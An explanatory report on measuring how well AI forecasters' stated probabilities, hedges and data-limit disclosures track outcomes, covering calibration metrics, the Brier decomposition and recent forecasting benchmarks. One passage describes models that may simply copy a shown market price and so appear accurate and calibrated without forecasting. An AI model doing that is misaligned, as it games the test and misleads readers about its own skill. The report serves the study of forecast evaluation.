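# Stated uncertainty and disclosed data limits as signals of AI forecast quality

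## What a forecast says about its own reliability, and how that is measured

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now forecast elections, prices and policy outcomes, both for ordinary users and in organised tests. Their forecasts usually come with some indication of how far to trust them, such as a percentage, a cautious phrase or a remark about evidence the model could not find. Researchers can use data to test whether these indications help readers tell good forecasts from bad ones. Most of the tools for doing so are older than the models. Meteorologists developed them to check weather forecasts, and psychologists later applied them to people in forecasting tournaments.

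Suppose a user asks whether a country's governing party will keep its majority in an election three weeks away, and a model replies, "73% likely. Turnout is hard to predict, and I found no polls from the last month." This reply contains three signals. The 73% is a stated probability, the number a model gives for the chance of an event. The words about turnout are a hedge, a word or phrase that expresses uncertainty. The remark about polls is a disclosure of data limits, a statement that relevant evidence is missing, old or unreliable.

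A reader has to check each of these in a different way. After the election, the reader can add the 73% to a tally of the model's other forecasts. "Hard to predict" has no fixed numerical meaning, so to test it a reader must either assign it a number or count how often it accompanies misses. The disclosure is a claim about the evidence, so a reader can check it before the election by looking for recent polls. Even an accurate disclosure is useless if the model adds it to every forecast. It is informative only if the model makes it more often when data are missing than when they are complete.

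### From a question to an outcome

A forecast can be scored only if the event is clearly defined, so test questions come with a resolution rule that fixes in advance what counts as "yes" and which source will be used to check. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, built a test called FABench from 287 yes-or-no questions, all posed as of July 1, 2026. One asks whether the first estimate of British GDP growth for the second quarter will exceed 0.6%, the first estimate for the previous quarter. The answer comes from an Office for National Statistics release on August 13. Another asks whether the Seattle Seahawks will beat the New England Patriots in the opening game of the American football season. A tie counts as "no", and if the game is postponed past its scheduled day, the question stays unresolved.

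The model receives the question, the rule and the deadline, and in most runs it can search material published before the forecast date. It returns a probability from 0 to 1 that the "yes" condition will be met, with a short rationale. The researchers later record the outcome from the named source as 1 for yes or 0 for no, and drop questions whose outcome they cannot establish. ForecastBench, another test, uses events that have not happened yet. According to Epoch AI, it draws questions from prediction markets and public databases and adds new questions and resolutions every night.

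The accuracy and calibration scores that Wang and colleagues report use only the model's probability. If the model hedges or discloses data limits, it does so in its rationale, so a test designed this way doesn't measure either signal.

Some researchers elicit a model's confidence in its answer instead of the probability of an event. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) pose questions that call for a name or a short phrase, and prompt the model for an answer and the probability that it is correct. The two numbers are easy to confuse because, on a yes-or-no question, they are equal when the model forecasts "yes". When it forecasts "no", its confidence is one minus the probability of the event, so a model that gives the governing party a 20% chance of keeping its majority is answering "no" with 80% confidence.

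Confusing the probability of "yes" with confidence in the answer given can spoil a whole set of results. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a market where people trade contracts on future events. The prompt asked for "yes" or "no", then for a number from 0 to 100 expressing confidence that the answer is "yes". But it also said that when the model was 70% confident, it should be correct about 70% of the time, which describes confidence in the answer given. One model, GPT-5.2-XHigh, gave a number of 50 or more on 299 of the 300 questions. Only 40% of the questions resolved yes, and the model was right on 65.3%, so at least 76 of its right answers must have been "no". Nearly all of those came with a number of 50 or more.

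Nel scored these numbers as probabilities of "yes" and reported that the model was right on only 33.7% of the forecasts it put at 90% or above. The paper also gives an error rate of 27.7% for forecasts above 90%, which would make about 72% of them right. The two figures cannot both be shares of right answers. The lower one looks like the share of questions that resolved "yes". If so, much of the miscalibration Nel found in this model comes from treating its confidence in its answer as the probability of "yes".

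### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will happen. Researchers often plot calibration as a curve. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), for instance, groups forecasts into equally wide ranges of stated probability and plots the share of events in each range that happened. With perfect calibration, the curve lies on the diagonal.

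The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses such a curve into one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average stated value in group b − observed frequency in group b|

N is the number of forecasts and n_b is the number in group b. A score of zero is best. Wang and colleagues compare stated probabilities with how often the answer was "yes". *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to compare confidence in the answer with the share of right answers.

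The ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports overconfidence, defined as average confidence minus the share of right answers. The eleven models in the study were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time, so their overconfidence was 9 percentage points.

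The ECE also depends on the grouping. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports an ECE of 0.050 with fifteen groups and 0.034 with ten for the same 842 answers, using a confidence measure taken from a model's internal activity.

Chance also inflates ECE. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of ten events, the number that happen will differ from the expected seven by about 1.1 on average, a gap of 0.11. With 287 forecasts spread evenly over ten groups, perfect calibration would still produce an ECE of roughly 0.06. Wang and colleagues report 0.058 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which is hard to distinguish from perfect calibration on a test of that size. Their figure of 0.110 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is harder to attribute to chance.

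Discrimination is a separate property: how well higher stated values separate events that happen from events that do not, or right answers from wrong ones. Its usual measure is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Sarfati and colleagues explain it as a bet. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence; the AUROC is the share of such bets that you would win. For stated probabilities the draw is one event that happened and one that did not:

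AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) notes that AUROC gives ties half credit, so a forecaster with no discrimination scores 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so a calibrated model that halved all of them would keep its AUROC but lose its calibration. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC because the confidence that models report is often wrong in scale but may still rank answers usefully.

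### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score, named after the author of a 1950 paper on verifying weather forecasts, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The 73% in the election forecast would score 0.27² = 0.073 if the party kept its majority and 0.73² = 0.533 if it lost it. A constant forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

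The Brier score is "strictly proper". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* explains that this means forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is q and states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. The institute also proposes a more readable version, the Brier Index, equal to 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Always forecasting 50% earns 50 points, and a perfect forecaster earns 100.

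If a model is scored only on its confidence in its own answer, it could name an absurd winner, state 0% confidence and receive a perfect score. The scoring rule in Chandak and colleagues' prompt prevents this by subtracting an extra point for every wrong answer. A right answer given with confidence p scores −(1 − p)² and a wrong one scores −1 − p², so a wrong answer at 0% confidence still scores −1.

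A Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination, and a standard piece of algebra from weather forecasting takes them apart. Group the forecasts by stated value. Group k holds n_k forecasts with stated value p_k, and a share o_k of its events happened. The base rate, the share of all events that happened, is ō. Then:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + inherent uncertainty

calibration error = Σ (n_k / N) × (p_k − o_k)²

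discrimination = Σ (n_k / N) × (o_k − ō)²

inherent uncertainty = ō × (1 − ō)

Meteorologists call the terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. The last depends only on the questions and is largest when half of them resolve yes.

Two hypothetical forecasters show how much the terms can differ. Both answer the same 100 questions, of which 40 resolve yes, so the inherent uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Forecaster A gives every question a 40% chance. Forecaster B gives 95% on 50 questions, of which 35 resolve yes, and 5% on the other 50, of which 5 resolve yes.

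A gives every event a 40% chance, and 40% of the events happen, so its calibration is perfect. Its discrimination is zero, and its Brier score is 0.24. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes similarly that if a model's stated confidence always equals its overall accuracy, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, even though right and wrong answers get the same score.

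Events happened 70% of the time when B forecast 95% and 10% of the time when it forecast 5%. The calibration error is ½ × 0.25² + ½ × 0.05² = 0.0325, and the discrimination is ½ × 0.3² + ½ × 0.3² = 0.09. The Brier score is 0.0325 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.1825. The ECE, which averages the gaps without squaring them, is 0.15. The AUROC is based on 40 × 60 = 2,400 pairs. B orders 1,575 of them correctly and ties 750, which gives 0.81.

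| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: 95% or 5% | 0.0325 | 0.09 | 0.1825 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| B restated: 70% or 10% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.81 |

B is badly calibrated but still the better forecaster, because its forecasts partly distinguish events that happen from events that don't. More generally, according to *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), a forecast is useful, meaning that it beats the base rate, if its discrimination exceeds its calibration error.

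The last row of the table replaces each probability B gave with how often the event happened when B gave it. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (Siegert) shows that calibration error and discrimination are each a difference between two Brier scores. Replacing B's probabilities improves its score from 0.1825 to 0.15, and that gain of 0.0325 is its calibration error. Forecasting the base rate every time scores 0.24, which is 0.09 worse than the corrected forecast, and that difference is B's discrimination. The correction uses outcomes that nobody knew when B made its forecasts, so the gain could be smaller on new questions. Methods for correcting a model's probabilities in advance are covered later.

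Nothing comparable would rescue A. A constant forecast contains no differences between questions for a correction to work on.

Ghosh and colleagues found a real pair of this kind when they compared two measures of confidence in small language models, although the models were answering trivia and mathematics questions, not forecasting. For the first measure, the model chose one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", which the researchers converted to probabilities. The second was the agreement among ten answers sampled from the model for each question. The labels had the lower ECE (0.033 against 0.068), but half the discrimination (0.032 against 0.064) and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). Their probabilities stayed close to the base rate, much as Forecaster A's do.

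A Brier score is therefore a poor measure of calibration. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranks fifteen models by Brier score and treats a lower score as better calibration. By that standard, B would be better calibrated than A. Wang and colleagues warn that a good Brier score does not show that a reader can take the probabilities at face value.

A low Brier score also doesn't prove much insight into the individual questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) makes this point in arguing for comparison with the base rate. If 3% of events happen, a forecaster who always says 3% scores 0.029 without knowing anything about any of them. Nel makes the comparison with a skill score, 1 minus the ratio of the Brier score to the inherent uncertainty, which is 0 for A and 0.24 for B. Siegert adds that the base rate is often too easy to beat and recommends comparing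 with the best forecast otherwise available. For the FABench questions that also trade on the prediction market Polymarket, Wang and colleagues use the market price from about a minute before the forecast date as the comparison.

All of B's figures so far treat its numbers as probabilities of "yes", but the same forecasts can also be scored as confidence in the answer. B answers "yes" 50 times and "no" 50 times, always with 95% confidence, and is right on 80 questions. The Brier score stays at 0.1825, because the squared error is the same under both readings. However, the split becomes 0.0225 − 0 + 0.16, and the AUROC falls from 0.81 to 0.5. B's probabilities of "yes" tend to be higher for events that happen, but its confidence is 95% whether its answer is right or wrong. The underlying problem, which Merkle and Hartman (2018) describe in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically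 heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, is that calibration and discrimination values depend on which outcome the analyst counts as the event. Two published AUROC figures are comparable only if both use probabilities of "yes" or both use confidence in the answer.

### When a signal should change a reader's mind

A signal is trustworthy if it should change the reader's estimate of the forecast's quality, meaning either the chance that the answer is right or the size of the error to expect. A statement can be sincere and accurately worded without meeting this standard.

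Suppose that a model's forecasts are right 80% of the time, and that the remark about missing polls appears in 20% of the forecasts that prove right and 60% of those that prove wrong. A reader who sees the remark should lower the estimated chance that the forecast is right from 80% to 57%, and a reader who doesn't see it should raise the estimate to 89%. If the remark appears equally often in right and wrong forecasts, the estimate should stay at 80%, however candid the remark sounds.

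A stated probability implies how large its own error should be. For a calibrated forecaster, a probability p has an expected squared error of p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 90%. B's 95% implies an error of about 0.05, but on the fifty questions where B said 95%, the average error was 0.27, worse than if B had said 50% every time. Someone who knows B's record can still rely on the forecast by reading "95%" as "about 70%", but a newcomer who takes it literally will be misled.

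The same signal can be informative in one comparison and worthless in another, and three comparisons need separate evidence.

A reader who has twenty forecasts from one model and time to double-check five needs to know whether the model's more confident forecasts turn out better than its less confident ones. AUROC on that model's answers measures this, and calibration hardly matters for this purpose.

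A comparison between models tests whether the one that sounds surer, hedges less, or admits more gaps is the better forecaster. The result can be the opposite of the pattern within each model. Suppose model X states 60% confidence on 50 questions and is right on 35, then states 80% on another 50 and is right on 45. Model Y states 80% on the first 50 and is right on 25, then 95% on the rest and is right on 35. Within each model, higher confidence goes with more right answers. Yet Y, the more confident model, gets only 60 questions right, while X gets 80. The same stated confidence also means different things from the two models, since X is right 90% of the time when it states 80% and Y is right 50% of the time.

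Comparing models also requires that they answer the same questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objects that superforecasters, people with some of the most accurate records in forecasting tournaments, answered a fixed set of ForecastBench questions in mid-2024, whereas AI systems now answer entirely different ones. Scores are adjusted for question difficulty, but the comparison is still partly an extrapolation. Refusals cause a similar but smaller problem. In one FABench run, GPT-6 Astra answered 265 of the 287 questions, declining mostly political ones, and its score covers only those it answered.

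The same model can be used in settings that differ in subject, difficulty, prompt wording or access to a search tool. Michael and colleagues asked models to guess a person's age at death and state their confidence that the guess was within a given number of years. With the narrowest margin, the models averaged 34.2% confidence when the true chance was 9.6%, but they tended to be underconfident on easy versions. A correction learned at one level of difficulty would therefore make their stated confidence less accurate at the other.

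Search can also improve accuracy while worsening calibration. When Wang and colleagues gave the small model Qwen3.6-35B access to sources, its Brier Index improved, but its calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.125 to 0.139. The Brier Index also depends on the mix of questions. In two earlier question sets from the same project, 22% and 63% of the questions resolved yes. A constant forecast at the base rate scores 58.4 index points on the first set and 51.7 on the second, a difference of almost seven points that doesn't reflect forecasting skill.

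All these measures describe collections of forecasts. Merkle and Hartman define calibration by the long-run proportion of events that happen, which can't be observed from a single event. If the governing party loses its majority after the model gave it a 73% chance of keeping one, the model may still be perfectly calibrated, because 27 in every 100 such forecasts should fail. The loss is at most weak evidence against the model. A calibrated model would have a 27% chance of such a failure, and a badly overconfident model whose "73%" events happen only half the time would have a 50% chance. A single failure therefore shifts the odds between the two by a factor of less than two. The exception is a stated probability of 100%, which one failure is enough to refute.

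Ten forecasts at 73% are also too few to show whether a forecaster is calibrated, since a calibrated forecaster will get five or fewer right about one time in ten. Out of a hundred such forecasts, a calibrated forecaster would almost never get fifty or fewer right, provided the events are independent. A hundred forecasts about constituencies in the same election do not meet that condition, because one error shared by all the polls can make most of the forecasts wrong.

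## How closely models' stated probabilities match outcomes

Several tests have now collected hundreds or thousands of AI forecasts with known outcomes, enough to judge a forecaster. Most measure accuracy, on which the best AI systems roughly caught up with the best human forecasters in 2026. Fewer measure calibration, and their results range from very good to very poor. Much of this variation comes from differences in what researchers asked and how they scored the answers.

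### How accurate AI forecasters are

The claim that AI has caught up comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026. It rests largely on ForecastBench, the nightly updated test described earlier. The top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but don't establish it.

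These systems do more than ask a chatbot a question. Cassi's, for example, generates sub-questions and search queries, retrieves recent material, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to produce the final number. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems, so someone who asks a chatbot is probably using a weaker forecaster than the system that reached parity.

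Half of ForecastBench's questions are "dataset" questions, which software generates from series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market" questions from prediction platforms such as Polymarket. AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In July, Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute gives the market result more weight because market questions often require judgement about one-off events.

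The human forecasts date from mid-2024 and cover different questions from the AI systems' forecasts. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that they come from 39 superforecasters and that only 57 of their market questions have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the comparison grows less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

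*Not So Fast* is a reply from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services. The company objects that the 2024 participants worked largely alone and updated little, although randomised trials have found that teams outperform individuals. It also objects that some "market" questions, such as whether Messi will outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are nothing like the problems decision-makers bring to forecasters.

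Its most serious objection is that models can copy the market price. For each market question, ForecastBench shows forecasters the price from ten days before their forecasts are due. The forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. A system that repeats the price will look about as accurate and well calibrated as the market, even though it has done no forecasting of its own.

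Dominus tested this on about 423,000 resolved forecasts. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the price, and none scored significantly better after correction for multiple tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it. Without the price, the institute's own baseline models scored a median of 51.5 points on the Brier Index, barely more than a constant forecast of 50% would score. With the price, they scored 68.1, below the 70.9 they would have scored by submitting it unchanged.

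The superforecasters also had the market price, so the objection that Cassi's system copied it applies to them too. The objection limits the claim of parity to questions with a market, but doesn't refute it. On those questions, Cassi's system and the superforecasters both seem to improve slightly on a price that is already accurate. These results don't show how well either would do on questions without a market.

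Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids relying on an old baseline by giving people and AI systems the same questions at nearly the same time. Its human team is made up of ten professional forecasters, known as Pros. Metaculus says the Pros could see and discuss one another's forecasts in the spring 2026 tournament, which partly answers the complaint about people working alone. The AI team is made up of the ten systems that did best on a separate set of questions.

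On a yes-or-no question, a team's head-to-head score on the platform is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability for the actual outcome to the other team's. In the second quarter of 2025 the AI team averaged −20, roughly equivalent to giving the actual outcome 18% less probability than the Pros did. In spring 2026 it averaged −1.25 over 99 questions, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the summer, far too small a difference to distinguish from chance. Good Judgment's statement that the Pros have led these contests "by a large margin" was true in 2025 but not in 2026.

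The best individual human forecasters may still have an edge. Four of the ten Pros outscored every AI system in the summer tournament. But *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August 2026. De Neufville works with one of the competing AI companies.

All this evidence concerns ordinary questions about whether or when something will happen. About a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as whether a market crash would become more likely if one party won an election. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on such questions.

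### Two tests on questions from the same market

None of these scores isolates calibration. A Brier score combines it with discrimination, and a head-to-head score only compares two forecasters. Even if a model scores as well as another forecaster, the events it gives an 80% chance may not happen about 80% of the time.

A few outcomes are not enough to judge calibration. Good Judgment reports that in September 2025, superforecasters put the chance of an interest rate cut by the US Federal Reserve at 100%, while an AI system was for a time below 90%. The Fed did cut rates, so forecasting 100% instead of 90% improved the Brier score on that event by 0.01, but it would have worsened the score by 0.19 had there been no cut. Only a long run of such forecasts could show which probability was better calibrated.

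Two studies measured calibration on questions from Kalshi and reached opposite conclusions. Nel found poor calibration using a test called KalshiBench. Its 300 questions resolved in October and November 2025, after the training data of all five models ended, and each prompt contained only the question and its description. The reported expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2-XHigh. Nel concluded that all the models were overconfident and that extended reasoning makes calibration worse.

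As described earlier, GPT-5.2-XHigh seems to have given its confidence in whichever answer it chose, and Nel then scored that number as the probability of "yes". Readers can check this inference and extend it to the other models using the paper's other tables, because a model that gives the probability of "yes" should produce a number below 50 about as often as it answers "no".

| Model | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 | Reported ECE | Average confidence minus share right (points) |
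|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.297 | 16.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 231 | 1 | 0.395 | 14.8 |

Claude's numbers fit well with their intended meaning, the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2-XHigh answered "no" 231 times but gave only one number below 50, which makes no sense under that meaning. The other three models fall in between, as if they used the intended meaning on some questions and a different one on the rest. Claude also has by far the lowest ECE, and GPT-5.2-XHigh has the highest.

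The last column largely avoids the confusion. It uses the average confidence that Nel reports in a separate table, and those averages match the rest of the data only if all numbers below 50 are first subtracted from 100. This conversion gives confidence in the answer under either reading, because a 20 that means a 20% chance of "yes" becomes 80% confidence in "no", while an 80 that already means 80% confidence in "no" stays at 80.

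On this basis, all five models are still overconfident, by 4.5 to 16 points, but GPT-5.2-XHigh is no longer the worst. Its stated probabilities of 90% or more averaged 96%, and about 72% of those answers were right, a gap of about 24 points rather than the 62 in the paper. The gap is approximate because the two tables may treat forecasts of exactly 90% differently.

Two more of Nel's conclusions are in doubt. The argument that extended reasoning harms calibration depends mainly on GPT-5.2-XHigh's ECE. The finding that four of the five models did worse than always forecasting the base rate depends on Brier scores calculated from the same misread numbers. All of this is an inference from published totals, and confirming it would require rescoring the individual replies. Even so, GPT-5.2-XHigh's near-certain forecasts were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

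*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) reports a much more favourable result. Its test, Prophet Arena, covers 1,367 events that resolved before October 11, 2025. For each event, every model received the same news reports, gathered by a search agent, and the latest market prices and trading volumes. The models returned a probability of "yes" and a short rationale. They didn't have to give a separate "yes" or "no" answer, so there was less room for the confusion that affected KalshiBench.

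Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had expected calibration errors between 0.041 and 0.043. The error was 0.060 for Llama-4-Scout, 0.067 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.069 for the market prices. Weaker models among the 23 tested had errors as high as 0.2. Since the strongest models were better calibrated than the market, they can't simply have repeated its prices.

They were not clearly more accurate than the market, though. GPT-5's Brier score was 0.184 and the market's was 0.187, a difference well within the margin of error. Betting a dollar on each question according to GPT-5's forecasts would have returned about 94 cents on average.

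Models may appear well calibrated on Prophet Arena partly because many of its questions are easy. The 1,367 events contain 72,136 yes-or-no propositions, an average of 53 per event, and the ECE counts each proposition equally. If thirty teams are competing for a championship, a model can give nearly all of them a very low probability of winning and be right about nearly all. Yang and colleagues report that forecasts near 0% and 100% were frequent, and that the best and worst calibrated models differed mainly at those extremes. A low ECE on this test is therefore weaker evidence about forecasts of 60% or 70%, where readers are most likely to want guidance, than about forecasts near 0% or 100%.

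### Hard questions and easy ones

A model's overconfidence also depends on how hard the questions are. Michael and colleagues studied this in an experiment whose main analyses they preregistered. They gave eleven models five existing tests, covering trivia, logic, reading and the detection of false answers, and a new test, LifeEval, the age-at-death task described earlier. Only LifeEval resembles forecasting, and none of the tests concerns news events.

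The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where their average accuracy was 58.6%. All but the smallest model were underconfident on easier science and reading questions. Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

LifeEval gives the clearest evidence that models' confidence rises too little as a task gets easier, because it calculated the true chance of success from official life tables. When it widened the permitted margin of error from one year to 20, the true chance rose by 82 points, to 92.0%, while the models' average confidence rose by only 46 points, to 80.5%.

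Michael and colleagues consider regression to the mean the simplest explanation. If stated confidence is only a noisy indicator of accuracy, it will vary less with difficulty than accuracy does, so it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones even if the model has no general tendency to exaggerate. Sorting tests by the models' scores can also produce part of the effect, because a test on which models happened to do badly will seem harder and the models will seem more overconfident on it. Sorting can't explain the LifeEval result, because the life tables fix the difficulty regardless of the models' answers.

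Some models also adjusted their confidence to question difficulty far more than others did. The researchers measured how much overconfidence rose as questions became harder, on a scale where 0 means overconfidence did not change and 1 means confidence stayed the same regardless of difficulty. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, averaged 0.17. The six ordinary chat models averaged 0.73, and Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996. The correlation between stated confidence and the true chance of being right was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others.

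Each of these reasoning models was therefore more likely to be right when it stated higher confidence. But differences in confidence between models were a poor guide to which model to trust. On LifeEval, Claude Haiku 3 averaged 80% confidence and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 53%, yet both had a true chance of success of about 53%. On KalshiBench, Qwen3-235B was about eight percentage points more confident on average than Claude Opus 4.5, but was right slightly less often.

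ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested fifteen models on ConfidenceBench, a private set of 200 multiple-choice questions about subjects such as spatial reasoning and arithmetic. They stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, at 82.7%, was not the best calibrated. They based this on the Brier score, where Claude Opus 4.6 came first by a margin so small that both models' scores round to 0.103.

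The ECE supports the claim somewhat better. GPT-5 at its standard setting had the lowest ECE, 0.067, compared with 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. However, Gemini's figure varied by about 0.019 between runs, so even this ranking is uncertain. Across all fifteen models, the more accurate ones were mostly better calibrated. The five most accurate all had an ECE below 0.09, and the three least accurate all had one above 0.16.

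In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5 had nearly the same ECE at low reasoning effort (0.078) as at high effort (0.076), so these results are also no evidence that reasoning harms calibration.

### Why the figures differ

The results look contradictory when compared. The table also includes the two figures given earlier from Wang and colleagues' FABench, which are the most recent.

| Test | Questions | Evidence supplied | ECE |
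|---|---|---|---|
| KalshiBench (Nel) | 300 market questions | Question and description | 0.120 to 0.395, as reported |
| Prophet Arena (Yang and colleagues) | 1,367 events, 76% of them sports | News and market prices | 0.041 to 0.067 for five highlighted models |
| FABench (Wang and colleagues) | 287 yes-or-no questions | Searchable sources in most runs | 0.058 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.110 for Claude Opus 5.5 |
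| LifeEval (Michael and colleagues) | 808 age-at-death questions | None | 0.025 to 0.267 |
| ConfidenceBench (ffrench-Constant and colleagues) | 200 multiple-choice questions | None | 0.067 to 0.344 |

Model age can't explain the largest disagreement, which is between KalshiBench and Prophet Arena. KalshiBench used newer models, including GPT-5.2 where Prophet Arena had GPT-5, and got worse results on questions from the same market. Newer models are often better calibrated than their predecessors, but not always. On ConfidenceBench, ECE improved from 0.169 to 0.110 and then 0.096 across successive versions of Claude Sonnet, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models in the test, had the worst ECE.

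The wording of KalshiBench's prompt probably explains much of the difference. Yang and colleagues found that most models' calibration held steady when the prompt or the method of obtaining probabilities changed, so small changes of wording may not matter much. An instruction that leaves unclear which probability the model should give is a bigger problem, because the researcher may score the wrong quantity.

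Prophet Arena's models also saw recent news and a market price that combined the judgement of many traders, while KalshiBench's models had to rely on training data up to seven months old. It is unclear how much of the improvement in calibration came from the news and how much from the prices. Search alone doesn't guarantee better calibration. As noted earlier, access to sources made one small model on FABench more accurate but slightly worse calibrated.

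The evidence also affects how difficult the questions are. The models tested on KalshiBench answered 64% to 69% of its questions correctly, and a model that always answered "no" would have been right on 60%. The hard-easy effect predicts overconfidence on a test this hard. Prophet Arena has more questions on which a model can be both confident and right, because many of them concern unlikely outcomes.

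Chance also inflates the ECE on a test of about 300 questions, so some of Claude Opus 4.5's 0.120 on KalshiBench is likely to be noise. Prophet Arena has many more forecasts, which reduces this error, although propositions about the same event are not independent.

As of late 2026, the evidence supports limited trust in models' stated probabilities. A strong model with access to current sources can come close to good calibration on ordinary yes-or-no events. The FABench results show that two leading models of the same period can still differ noticeably in calibration. No study has established a correction that suits every model, so a fixed adjustment such as subtracting ten points would improve some forecasts and make others worse.

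### Forecasts of AI progress

Alexander writes that forecasting techniques that work well in other fields seem to fail when the subject is AI itself, and that every year the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would advance. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize) that year. One of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI in November. Alexander also cites Benjamin Todd's long list of similar failures, but reports that some experts doubt there is a problem with AI forecasting at all.

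At least one forecast in the field has been fairly close. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that models would match superforecasters on ForecastBench in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. It extrapolated from the past rate of improvement, at a time when superforecasters still led by 0.017 Brier points. The institute announced likely parity in July 2026, well inside the interval but about four months before the central estimate, so this forecast also underestimated the pace of improvement.

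Knowing the subject may not be enough to avoid such errors. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people on long-term risks, including those from AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts in these fields did no better overall than superforecasters on 38 shorter-term questions that resolved by mid-2025. The result combines all the subjects, so it is weak evidence about AI alone.

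Alone, the Millennium Problem forecast would be weak evidence of poor calibration, as most single misses are. Several such misses in one field are stronger evidence. Suppose that AI advances given a 5% chance by forecasters actually happen either 5% or 30% of the time. If one such advance happens, the odds that the true rate is 30% rather than 5% increase by a factor of six, and if three independent ones happen, the odds increase by a factor of 216.

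That calculation is only fair if it also includes the unlikely advances that did not happen. Each of those shifts the odds back towards 5% by a factor of about 1.36. If three of thirteen unlikely advances happened, the overall shift towards 30% would be a factor of about ten. If three of sixty happened, the forecasters would be perfectly calibrated. A list of failed forecasts, however long, can't show how often a 5% forecast about AI comes true, because it leaves out the forecasts that succeeded.

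The misses are also unlikely to be independent. If many forecasts share one mistaken assumption about the pace of research, ten misses may amount to little more than one large mistake. But repeated misses in the same direction can show a pattern that a single miss can't. If forecasters keep expecting too little, a reader has grounds to suspect that the next low probability is also too low, and by more than bad luck would suggest.

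A forecaster can be well calibrated overall and still be poorly calibrated on AI. If 30 of a forecaster's 1,000 forecasts concern AI and are all 40 percentage points too low, they add at most 0.012 to the forecaster's overall expected calibration error (ECE). A general test would not reveal an error of that size, so someone would have to score the AI forecasts separately to find it.

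## How a model arrives at the probability it states

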